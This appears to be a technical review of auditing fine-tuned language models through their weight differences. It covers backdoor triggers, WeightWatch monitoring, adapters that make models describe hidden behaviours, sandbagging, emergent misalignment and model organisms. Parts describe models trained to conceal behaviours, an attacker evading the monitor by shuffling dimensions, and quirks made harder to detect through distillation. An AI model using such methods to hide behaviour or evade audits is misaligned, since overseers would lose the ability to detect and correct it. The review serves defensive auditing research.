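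Altaf's check for rounding is useful to anyone who computes a weight difference. Developers usually release weights in bf16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, so small changes can disappear. Between the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 52% of the weights were identical, and only 3% of the directions in the difference were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A very short fine-tune, such as AxeronAI's with its 25 steps, might have the same problem.

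The auditor also needs the right base model. The instruction-tuned stage of OLMo 2 1B comes from a checkpoint in a side branch, although the main release seems the obvious base. The cosine between its weights and the checkpoint's is 0.995. With the main release it is 0.00, which means that the two don't even share an initialisation. Subtracting the main release still gave a stable rank 4.4 times below noise, much like a genuine fine-tune. A plausible spectrum therefore doesn't prove that the auditor has the right base, but the mistake shows up in the cosine between the full weights, which takes almost no compute to calculate.

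### What LoRA adds to the original matrix

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy while changing the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix W_ft, rather than those of ΔW, with the singular vectors of W_base. They call a vector of W_ft an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of W_base is below a chosen threshold. In RoBERTa-base and Llama-2 7B, LoRA put many intruders among the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrices. Full fine-tuning put almost none there and mostly made small adjustments to existing strong directions. The intruders disappeared at very high LoRA ranks, such as 2,048 in a Llama-2 model trained on maths.

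One experiment weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on maths problems with rank-256 LoRA. Cutting these directions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language modelling. Across training runs on RoBERTa, the number of intruders correlated very strongly with such damage (0.97) but not significantly with task accuracy. Much of the strength of a LoRA fine-tune's most conspicuous directions may therefore be a side effect of how it was trained.

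### Rank-1 adapters and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, even though training on bad advice about one subject affects a model's behaviour on many others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies how robust emergent misalignment is, using the same kind of setup on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice as the training data. It compares a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices.

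With a single rank-1 adapter, the entire difference from the base model is one outer product. It adds one direction to the matrix's output, scaled by how strongly the input matches one pattern. SVD recovers the pattern and the direction exactly, apart from their signs. The scaling factor α/r is unusually large to make up for the small rank. In *An Emergent Mirage*, it is 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapters.

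A single strong direction can be enough to cause broad misbehaviour. But a fine-tune that can change more directions may not concentrate the same behaviour in one, and an auditor who develops a method on rank-1 model organisms is working on the easiest case.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, often for solving a checkable problem. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning changed fewer weights than supervised training and altered the original singular values less. Supervised updates for different tasks had large cosines, positive or negative, while reinforcement-learning updates were nearly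 at right angles. If that holds generally, a high cosine between two supervised fine-tunes is weak evidence that they learned the same thing, though it would be stronger evidence for two reinforcement-learning fine-tunes.

An update that changes few weights can still have high rank. The identity matrix, for example, is almost entirely zeros but has full rank. Earlier work that Altaf cites measured the rank of reinforcement-learning and preference-tuning updates at over 99% of the maximum, although that method counts weak directions as much as strong ones.

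The strongest direction's share of the squared size doesn't determine how much of the learned behaviour it carries. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that most of the improvement in reasoning lies in the strongest direction, even though it doesn't hold most of the squared size. This direction has to be scaled up to have much effect on its own. The paper proposes that the weaker directions are responsible for safety, robustness and finer points of alignment. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) describes a similar division in preference training. A few strong directions carry the dominant behaviour, while the rest are weak by themselves but appear necessary for breadth. If a hidden objective were in those weaker directions, an auditor who kept only the strongest direction would discard it.

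### A large change need not be the one that matters

Singular values give the strength of each direction, but they don't identify a behaviour. Altaf added a change to Qwen3-0.6B's base weights that had the same singular values as the real post-training update but random directions. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The released chat model, which has the real update, scored 64.5%, but with a different prompt format.

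Even the strongest directions may mostly reflect incidental features of the training. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. He also trained a control on the same pairs, but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them so that there was no consistent preference to learn. The first model chose the better answer in 65% of unseen pairs and the control in 51%, which is close to chance. But the strongest output directions of these two models overlapped by 0.27, almost as much as those of two genuine preference runs (0.28). The first model's strongest directions therefore came almost entirely from what it shared with the control, such as the prompts and the style of the answers, though this was one small model with a fairly weak preference.

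A backdoor can also appear in a weaker direction. In a poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan studied, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. They keep the top twenty directions from each matrix.

A backdoor's trigger can rank near the top even in a model without the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the input patterns that a backdoored fine-tune had learned. When the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger came first or second. It ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The input patterns show that the fine-tune learned to recognise the string, but an auditor has to run the model on a prompt containing the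 string to find out whether it activates a hidden behaviour.

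## Reading behaviour from the main directions of the weight change

The strongest output directions of ΔW are those along which fine-tuning most changed what the model writes into the residual stream. If the residual stream has an unusually large component along one of them, the learned behaviour may be active. Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor called WeightWatch on this idea, following a finding by Jain and colleagues (2024) that safety training changes activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference. WeightWatch requires the fine-tuned model, its base model and ordinary conversations, but no examples of the behaviour it is meant to catch.

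### Behavioural vectors and their normal range

For each layer, the auditor computes ΔW for the attention output matrix and the down-projection and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each. Zhong and Raghunathan call these behavioural vectors. A model with 32 layers, such as Llama-2 7B, has 2 × 20 × 32 = 1,280 of them.

The fine-tune then processes ordinary conversations. At every token, the monitor calculates the cosine between the residual stream after a layer and each of that layer's behavioural vectors. The lowest and highest cosines so far set each vector's normal range. The monitor flags a prompt if any vector's cosine falls outside its range at any token by more than 0.01, a tolerance for numerical error. For example, if a vector's cosine has stayed between −0.08 and 0.11 for thousands of conversations and reaches 0.30 at one token of a new prompt, the monitor flags the prompt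 and extends the range to 0.30.

Because the range keeps growing, the monitor detects novelty. It may miss a trigger that already occurred in the calibration conversations, and it may flag a new trigger only once. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore report how often the monitor catches a trigger the first time it appears.

The implementation keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies, because the model reacts differently to the two. It also skips the last three layers, which improves numerical stability.

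### How quickly false alarms become rare

The false positive rate has a simple upper bound. Take one behavioural vector and record its highest cosine in each of n − 1 ordinary conversations. If the next conversation comes from the same source, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same is true of the lowest value, which makes the chance of a false alarm 2/n for this vector. With t vectors, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

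P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n

For 1,280 vectors the bound is 2,560/n. It is still about 5% after 50,000 conversations and reaches 1% only after 256,000. Strictly, the implementation needs a looser bound of 4,640/n. It skips three layers, which leaves 1,160 vectors, but it uses separate ranges for users and replies, which doubles the number of limits that a conversation can break.

When Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on Llama 3.1 8B, the measured rate was much lower than the bound. It stayed between roughly 200/n and 500/n, so it reached 1% after roughly 20,000 to 50,000 conversations. The bound is loose because it counts a conversation once for every range it falls outside, and a conversation that is unusual in one direction is probably unusual in several.

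Both the proof and the measurement assume that new conversations resemble the old ones. If a company launches its chatbot in another country, the monitor could start flagging harmless messages because they are in a new language.

### Nine backdoor setups

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama-2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. These included five LoRA models, five models poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, and full fine-tunes. For the full fine-tunes, they averaged over 15 checkpoints per trigger type. They calibrated the monitor on 50,000 conversations, two-thirds from WildChat (logs of real chatbot use) and one-third from UltraChat (synthetic dialogues), and used a held-out tenth to measure false positives.

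| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
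| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight of the nine setups, and 66.7% in the ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan's summary gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. They attribute the low figure to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations. When they retrained the model with three made-up words as triggers, the monitor flagged 52.5% of prompts before the reply, nearly twice as many as with the original triggers, but only 69.7% by the end of the reply. Common words therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the retrained model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

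Detection also depended on how the researchers made the test models. Their first full fine-tunes used a small published dataset of uneven quality and produced incoherent text. On those models, the monitor detected 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered completions for the three types of trigger. After they rebuilt the dataset, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 93%. The older results presumably explain why *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) puts the method's detection rate at 56% to 100%.

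Two other methods did much worse on the five reinforcement-learning models. BEAT, which only queries the model, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%. The second method flags a prompt when the activation difference between the fine-tune and its base is unusually long. It caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, but also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. These models had learned to refuse harmful requests as well as to obey the trigger. Both behaviours produce a large activation difference, so its length doesn't distinguish them, but separate directions can.

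Subtracting the base model's weights also makes the monitor more reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices themselves, the monitor still detected every trigger in two of the five models. But in another it detected only 7%, with a false positive rate of nearly 10%, which is no better than chance.

The monitor can flag a prompt even when the model has no working backdoor. In the full fine-tunes, it caught every one-word trigger at step 100, but the backdoor was in place only after about 250 training steps. The monitor seems to detect strings that fine-tuning has made special to the model, whether or not they change the model's behaviour. Similarly, Petrowitsch and colleagues found a highly ranked trigger but no backdoor in a control model.

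Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method isn't robust against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could shuffle the fine-tune's hidden dimensions so that they no longer line up with the base model's, which would make the subtraction meaningless. But the auditor could notice this because the weight difference would be suspiciously large.

### Unlearned topics

A backdoor trigger is a distinctive string, but most learned behaviours respond to something broader, such as a subject. To test the monitor on subjects, Zhong and Raghunathan used unlearned models, fine-tunes meant to remove particular knowledge or capabilities. They calibrated the monitor on about 30,000 UltraChat conversations, excluding any on the unlearned subject, and then asked the models about that subject.

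| Model | Unlearned subject | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP ("Who's Harry Potter") | Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

To remove those conversations, the researchers had to know what each model had unlearned. An auditor examining an unknown fine-tune can't do this. If people regularly ask the WHP model about Harry Potter, those conversations will become part of the normal range.

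### Training emphases in OLMo, Llama and Qwen

To audit a model without a suspected behaviour in mind, Zhong and Raghunathan therefore read the conversations at the two ends of each range. In the WHP model, 1.8% of these conversations contained the words "Harry Potter", against 0.1% or less in the other five models they examined. The comparison is rough because the number of conversations differed between models.

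They then applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three widely used models. All three processed the same million conversations. For each end of each direction, GPT-5.1 read ten of the thirty most extreme conversations and wrote a label of at most ten English words describing what they had in common. The researchers counted keywords in these labels.

| Keyword in label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
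|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "step" | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| "translat" | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "politi" | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| "Midjourney" | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The labels concern chats in which the model writes prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan hadn't expected to find this in all three models.

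Many labels give little information about behaviour. "Multilingual" appears in 47% to 67% of them, and a typical one describes replies that stop at punctuation or mid-word. A short label can also leave out a real pattern. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, but the label mentioned only text that broke off mid-sentence.

Some of the differences between models did appear in their behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition maths problems, with no instruction to reason in steps, the word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's. But the label counts are a poor guide to how often a model shows a behaviour, since OLMo had fewer emoji labels than Llama and used emojis about four times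 as often. Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the chat models only with one another, not with their base models, so Qwen's frequent emoji use could predate its chat training.

OLMo allows a more direct check because its fine-tuning data is public. The researchers sampled 3,000 examples from its instruction and preference data and had a language model classify them by topic.

| Topic | Instruction data | Preference data | OLMo labels |
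|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emojis | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |

The method correctly identified Midjourney as a topic in the data, though it made up only about one example in a thousand. But the method produced no political labels, which would mislead an auditor, because politics was many times more common than Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present without changing behaviour much. For instance, OLMo solves only 8.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K despite all the maths it trained on, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B. That may be right, but it makes this check on the method hard to fail, because a common topic without labels no longer counts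 against it. An auditor can treat a clear label as a lead to test, but shouldn't take a missing one as evidence that the topic wasn't in the data.

### Training a model to describe its own change

An auditor could prompt the fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned, instead of looking for conversations that reveal the weight change. Models that haven't been trained for this task do it badly. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains an adapter to improve these descriptions.

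They start by making many fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known description yᵢ of what it learned. If τᵢ is the weight change of the i-th fine-tune, they then train a single LoRA adapter A to minimise

loss(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | q; θ_base + τᵢ + A)

This is low when each fine-tune, with the adapter A added, gives a high probability to its own correct description in answer to the question q. Training changes only A, and the fine-tunes stay frozen. Since the base model and the question are the same in every example, the adapter can do better than a general guess only by using τᵢ. After training, the auditor adds A to a new fine-tune of the same base and asks it the same question.

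For their first test, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 fine-tunes with rank-1 LoRA, each with a different favourite topic, such as the Roman Senate or population genetics. Each model refers to its topic only if the prompt starts with a code such as "Your SEP code is 432...", where the first three digits are specific to that model. For example, when asked whether language models are smart, a model whose topic is the NBA compares them to star basketball players if the code is correct and answers normally if it isn't. To keep the behaviour hidden, they penalised any departure from the base model's predictions during training when the code was wrong or missing. Each fine-tune of Qwen3-4B took 29 seconds on one GPU and cost about 1.6 cents, or about $77 for the full set, excluding the cost of generating the training text.

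The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes, then applied it to the remaining 100 and asked each one, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored each answer's similarity to the actual topic from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, "Artistic Expression" scored 4 for a model trained on "Art Exhibitions". The researchers also asked the fine-tunes the same question without the adapter for comparison. As a second comparison, they asked each fine-tune twenty general questions and had another language model guess the topic from its answers.

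| Base model | Direct question | Twenty questions | Twenty questions with trigger | DIT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On the three larger models, DIT did about as well without the trigger as asking twenty fixed questions did with it. A GPT-5.1 agent that could query both the fine-tune and its base did worse than the twenty questions, and on Qwen3-4B it hardly improved when given 100 queries. The DIT adapter also worked on triggers it wasn't trained on. It scored 4.58 on Qwen3-4B when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position in the prompt.

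The second test was of knowledge, not hidden behaviour. Each of 8,860 rank-8 LoRA fine-tunes was trained on 100 short news stories that expanded on one headline, such as a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver. The stories never included the headline and spread its content over several sentences. DIT was trained on 8,760 of the fine-tunes and tested on the other 100. When asked for the headline, it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Its advantage over an ordinary chat was smaller than in the first test. Asking the fine-tune to write a news story and then summarising the story scored 3.65 and 4.11 on the same two models.

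### Where the descriptions fail

DIT did not transfer between the two tests. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic fine-tunes. The results on Gemma3-4B were similar. The topic adapter finds hidden topics almost perfectly but is close to useless on a model that has memorised a news event, even though both fine-tunes are LoRA updates to the same base.

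Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test triggers right on any of the five base models, the result expected from random guessing. They suggest that reporting a trigger may be inherently harder than reporting a behaviour. A model may only need to activate something like the hidden behaviour to name it, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off.

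The topic adapter, trained only on rank-1 changes, still scored at least 4.5 on LoRA changes up to rank 64, but its results on full fine-tunes were mixed. It scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 43% of its answers got the lowest score. Asking the Qwen models twenty questions with the trigger scored 4.53, which shows that they had learned their topics. A larger adapter barely helped, so adapter size doesn't seem to be the problem.

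More varied training appears to improve transfer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to Llama 3.3 70B, using about 600 fine-tunes covering six kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful roles and quirks that rarely appear. They also added a training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to them. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. They found that model size was the most important factor. In a separate experiment on Qwen3, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

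But an adapter that makes a model confess can also produce false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of theirs to two models that sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability), and 33.0% of the responses reported something like sandbagging. So did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. An auditor would need many responses and a comparison with other fine-tunes before taking such a report seriously.

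### Traffic or labelled examples

WeightWatch can be set up without knowing what the fine-tune learned, but it can flag a behaviour only after it appears in a conversation. This may be acceptable for a live monitor, since an alarm is useful when a trigger is first used. It is a serious weakness in an audit before release, when nobody has typed the trigger yet. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the same kind of vectors into tokens, which doesn't require user conversations.

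DIT found the hidden topics without any triggered text, but it needs training on many labelled changes to the same base model that resemble the change under investigation. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter's average score was 2.32 after training on 36 fine-tunes, 3.78 after 145 and 4.49 after 582. Classifiers that use only the weights have the same requirement. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites detectors that separate poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones perfectly, but one of them needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and none of them describes what an adapter learned.

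Labels are easy to obtain when researchers implant the behaviour themselves, but harder to obtain for side effects, such as a customer-service fine-tune becoming less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face and their base models on 1,523 safety prompts and scored the change in each of 13 categories of harm. They then trained adapters to report those changes. Unlike a standard adapter, their own design receives the base model's output and the fine-tune's contribution as separate inputs at each layer. It generally gave better reports than the standard design, including on fine-tunes and categories of harm absent from its training.

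The two approaches could also work together. If DIT correctly detects that a fine-tune has a hidden topic but can't identify the trigger, the auditor still can't provoke the behaviour. WeightWatch could then monitor the deployed model for the first prompt that triggers the behaviour.

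## Why narrow training leaves a constant shift, and what weakens it

Minder and colleagues averaged the activation difference over 10,000 web texts at each of the first five token positions, which left a shift that the fine-tune adds regardless of the text. In most of the 33 model organisms, this shift encoded the training topic. An agent that was given the decoded shift and could ask five questions identified the broad purpose of 91% of the organisms. It isn't obvious why the topic should show up in the shift, since the web texts were unrelated to the training.

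### Overfitting to what every example shares

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model that represents "cake" from the first token will predict each document better than one that represents it only after the word has appeared. Representing "cake" while reading a weather report would be a mistake, but the training data contains no weather reports, so nothing corrects it.

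The earlier argument about low-rank changes leads to the same place. The part of the weight change that similar examples share is −ηN ḡx̄ᵀ, where x̄ is the average input and ḡ the average error signal. For an activation a from any text, it contributes

ΔW·a ≈ −ηN (x̄ · a) ḡ

Activations have much in common across texts, so x̄ · a is rarely zero, and the matrix shifts its output along the same line, set by ḡ, whether the text is a cake recipe or a weather report.

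### Putting the base model's activations back

To test the explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the shift and measured the effect on the loss, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. They ran the fine-tune and its base model side by side on the same text. At every token they replaced the fine-tune's activation along the shift δ̄ with the base model's, and left everything else alone:

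h̃ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if vectors have two coordinates and δ̄ points along the first, then h_base = (2, 5) and h_ft = (6, 4) give h̃ = (2, 4).

Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma3 1B), so the shift had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary pretraining text, removing it lowered the loss of the Qwen and Llama fine-tunes, as one would expect if the shift is a product of overfitting.

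Any such replacement disturbs a model a little, so the result needs a baseline. The researchers ran the base model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and used the difference between their activations as the baseline. Both activations come from the model's own processing, so their difference probably lies among the directions the model uses. A random direction would be a poor baseline because it might hardly affect what the later layers compute, and almost any other direction would look important beside it. The average effect of 64 activation differences chosen this way was generally close to zero.

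Gemma's loss on pretraining text rose slightly, but by about as much as with the baseline directions, so the test can't isolate the shift's effect on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the base model's values along any direction does some damage. On the fine-tuning documents, the effect was still well above the baseline.

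All these figures are averages over three organisms per model, each trained on documents that assert a false fact. The explanation is harder to apply to the model that prefers cats. Its shift decodes to cats, but the model was trained only on number sequences, so whatever the examples share isn't a topic in the ordinary sense.

### Adding unrelated text

If the model overfits because it trains only on the fine-tuning documents, adding other text should reduce the overfitting. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. They also measured how well each model had learned its false fact, using a score that combined a two-option question, an open question and a comparison of two descriptions of the world.

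The trace of the training topic in the shift weakened substantially at a ratio of 1:0.1, with only 4,000 unrelated texts. At 1:1, no agent that read the shift did better on average than naming the rough topic. At 1:2, steering with the shift hardly moved the output towards the fine-tuning data, although a few relevant tokens still appeared for Qwen.

In Llama, almost nothing of the trace was left at 1:0.1, but the score for the false fact also fell, so part of the improvement came from the model learning less. Qwen and Gemma lost considerably less of the false fact.

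A simple calculation suggests why so little unrelated text has such a large effect. Suppose the model could only add the same shift, of size s, to every text, and its loss grew with (s − 1)² on the fine-tuning documents and with s² on unrelated text. With m unrelated texts per document, the total (s − 1)² + m·s² is lowest at s = 1/(1 + m). A ratio of 1:0.1 (m = 0.1) would then shrink the shift by only 9%, which an auditor would barely notice. The drop in practice is much larger, which suggests that the model learns to represent the topic only where it is relevant. When all the training text is about cakes, nothing in training pushes the model to learn this.

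The researchers repeated the causal test on the models trained on the 1:2 mixture. Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents about half as much as before, even though these models had trained for three times as many steps. It now raised the loss slightly on pretraining text too, presumably because the shift also reflected the web pages in the mixture.

Mixing worked less well on emergent misalignment. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary chats to the bad advice on finance, medicine and sports, the trace weakened, but agents that could read it still did better than an agent with 50 questions and no access to it. The models also remained misaligned, so emergent misalignment doesn't depend on training only on bad advice. The subject of the advice affected the amount of misalignment far more than the mixing did. Finance produced the most and medicine the least.

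The other remedies they tried were less attractive:

- Using fewer documents weakened the trace in Qwen3 1.7B, but the model also learned the false facts less well.
- Blocking the shift's directions during training, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning, left a substantial trace in all three models. It changed how well the agent identified the training data in only one of them.
- Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so the restriction to a low rank isn't the cause.

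### Broader fine-tuning

Real fine-tunes often focus on one subject, but their training data is less uniform than 40,000 documents about one false claim. Minder and colleagues examined three such models, versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B (which accepts images as well as text) that other researchers had adapted to biomedical images, food or satellite pictures. The examples in these datasets resemble one another much less, and the trace was almost absent. Even so, an agent that had only the decoded shift did clearly better than one that could ask the model 50 questions. The first agent did worse when it was also allowed five questions. It could send only text, so it tended to describe an image in words, ask both models about it and lose track of its original, correct lead.

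Chat training left no clear trace in the shift between the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The shift was about as uninformative as the activations of either model alone, except at one position in Qwen, where it decoded to seven Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of". There is no way to tell whether these phrases mean anything without Alibaba's training data.

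The effect of a narrow fine-tune can stand out even against that of chat training. Minder and colleagues compared organisms made from the chat version with the raw model, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false fact. The agent still found the false fact about as well as when the chat version was the reference.

### Fine-tunes that act like one added vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how fine-tuned models infer things that no training example states. For example, a model trained on choices in which the right answer is always the cautious option can afterwards describe itself as cautious. A model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities can work out which real city "City 12345" is.

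A LoRA adapter on a single matrix of Gemma 3 12B worked as well for the risk task as adapters on every layer. Wang, Engels and colleagues recorded what such single-layer adapters added to the model at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. The adapters had rank 64 and could have used 64 directions, but almost everything they added lay along one. The rank-1 adapters that produce emergent misalignment, by contrast, can only add vectors along a single direction.

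The fixed direction also accounts for much of the behaviour. The researchers extracted it from an adapter that had learned a numerical function and added it to the original model as a steering vector. The steered model could then describe the function too, though less reliably than the fine-tuned model. The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter. These matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one with a backdoor, where models trained with either method failed a test of whether they could report their own backdoor.

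Some of these vectors are readable. With the logit lens, eight of the top ten tokens for the cautious model meant something like "reduce" or "caution", in several languages. The vectors for the functions and cities didn't decode into anything recognisable. An auditor can't rely on matching directions either, because training on the same function with different random seeds gave vectors with low cosine similarity. The adapters for school maths problems were also nearly unrelated.

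Adding the same vector to every prompt can still produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option only when a trigger was present. They added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last position draws on, so that the model picks up something favouring risk from the trigger when it is present and is unaffected otherwise. When they restored the original attention queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. A constant shift can therefore appear on ordinary text even when the learned behaviour needs a trigger that ordinary text lacks.

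These experiments mostly concern one matrix in one model, and in the function and city experiments the researchers added their trained vectors only at the code name. They show that a single direction can be enough, which makes the shifts Minder and colleagues found less surprising, but the experiments don't show that most fine-tunes work this way.

### Are narrow test models too easy?

Researchers use narrow model organisms as stand-ins for models that pick up a bad habit during ordinary, varied training. Minder and colleagues warn that if the stand-ins show clear traces of their training topic on every text, a method can do well on them and fail on models trained the ordinary way. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

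Later evidence on this advice is mixed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism has one of three harmless quirks: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. Within each group, they adjusted the training until all versions showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to read the quirk with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

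With the strength of the quirk held constant, mixing in unrelated data at 1:1 lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Mixed models did tend to be harder to read with the logit lens, which is closer to what Minder and colleagues used, but many of those results were too weak to count. Matching the quirk's strength may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier experiment, where mixing also weakened the false facts, especially in Llama. A fact that a model has barely learned is harder to find. But that can't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, which kept most of what they had learned.

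Other changes to the training had a larger and more consistent effect. One was building the quirk into the developer's own training. OLMo's training data is public, so Szablewski and colleagues could alter a small part of the preference data and rerun the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Another was distillation, in which a fresh model of the other type learns the quirk by imitating the responses of an organism that already has it.

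| How the researchers made the organism | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into OLMo's original DPO data | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Imitating an organism trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating an organism trained by separate DPO | 6.0% |
| Imitating an organism with the quirk built into DPO | 4.8% |

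Training a model to imitate an organism whose quirk came from a separate round of DPO takes much less compute than rerunning a developer's training, and the quirk is at least as hard to read from the result. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a detectable trace because its data is stylistically odd. A model that imitates another's everyday responses learns the quirk without the odd style.

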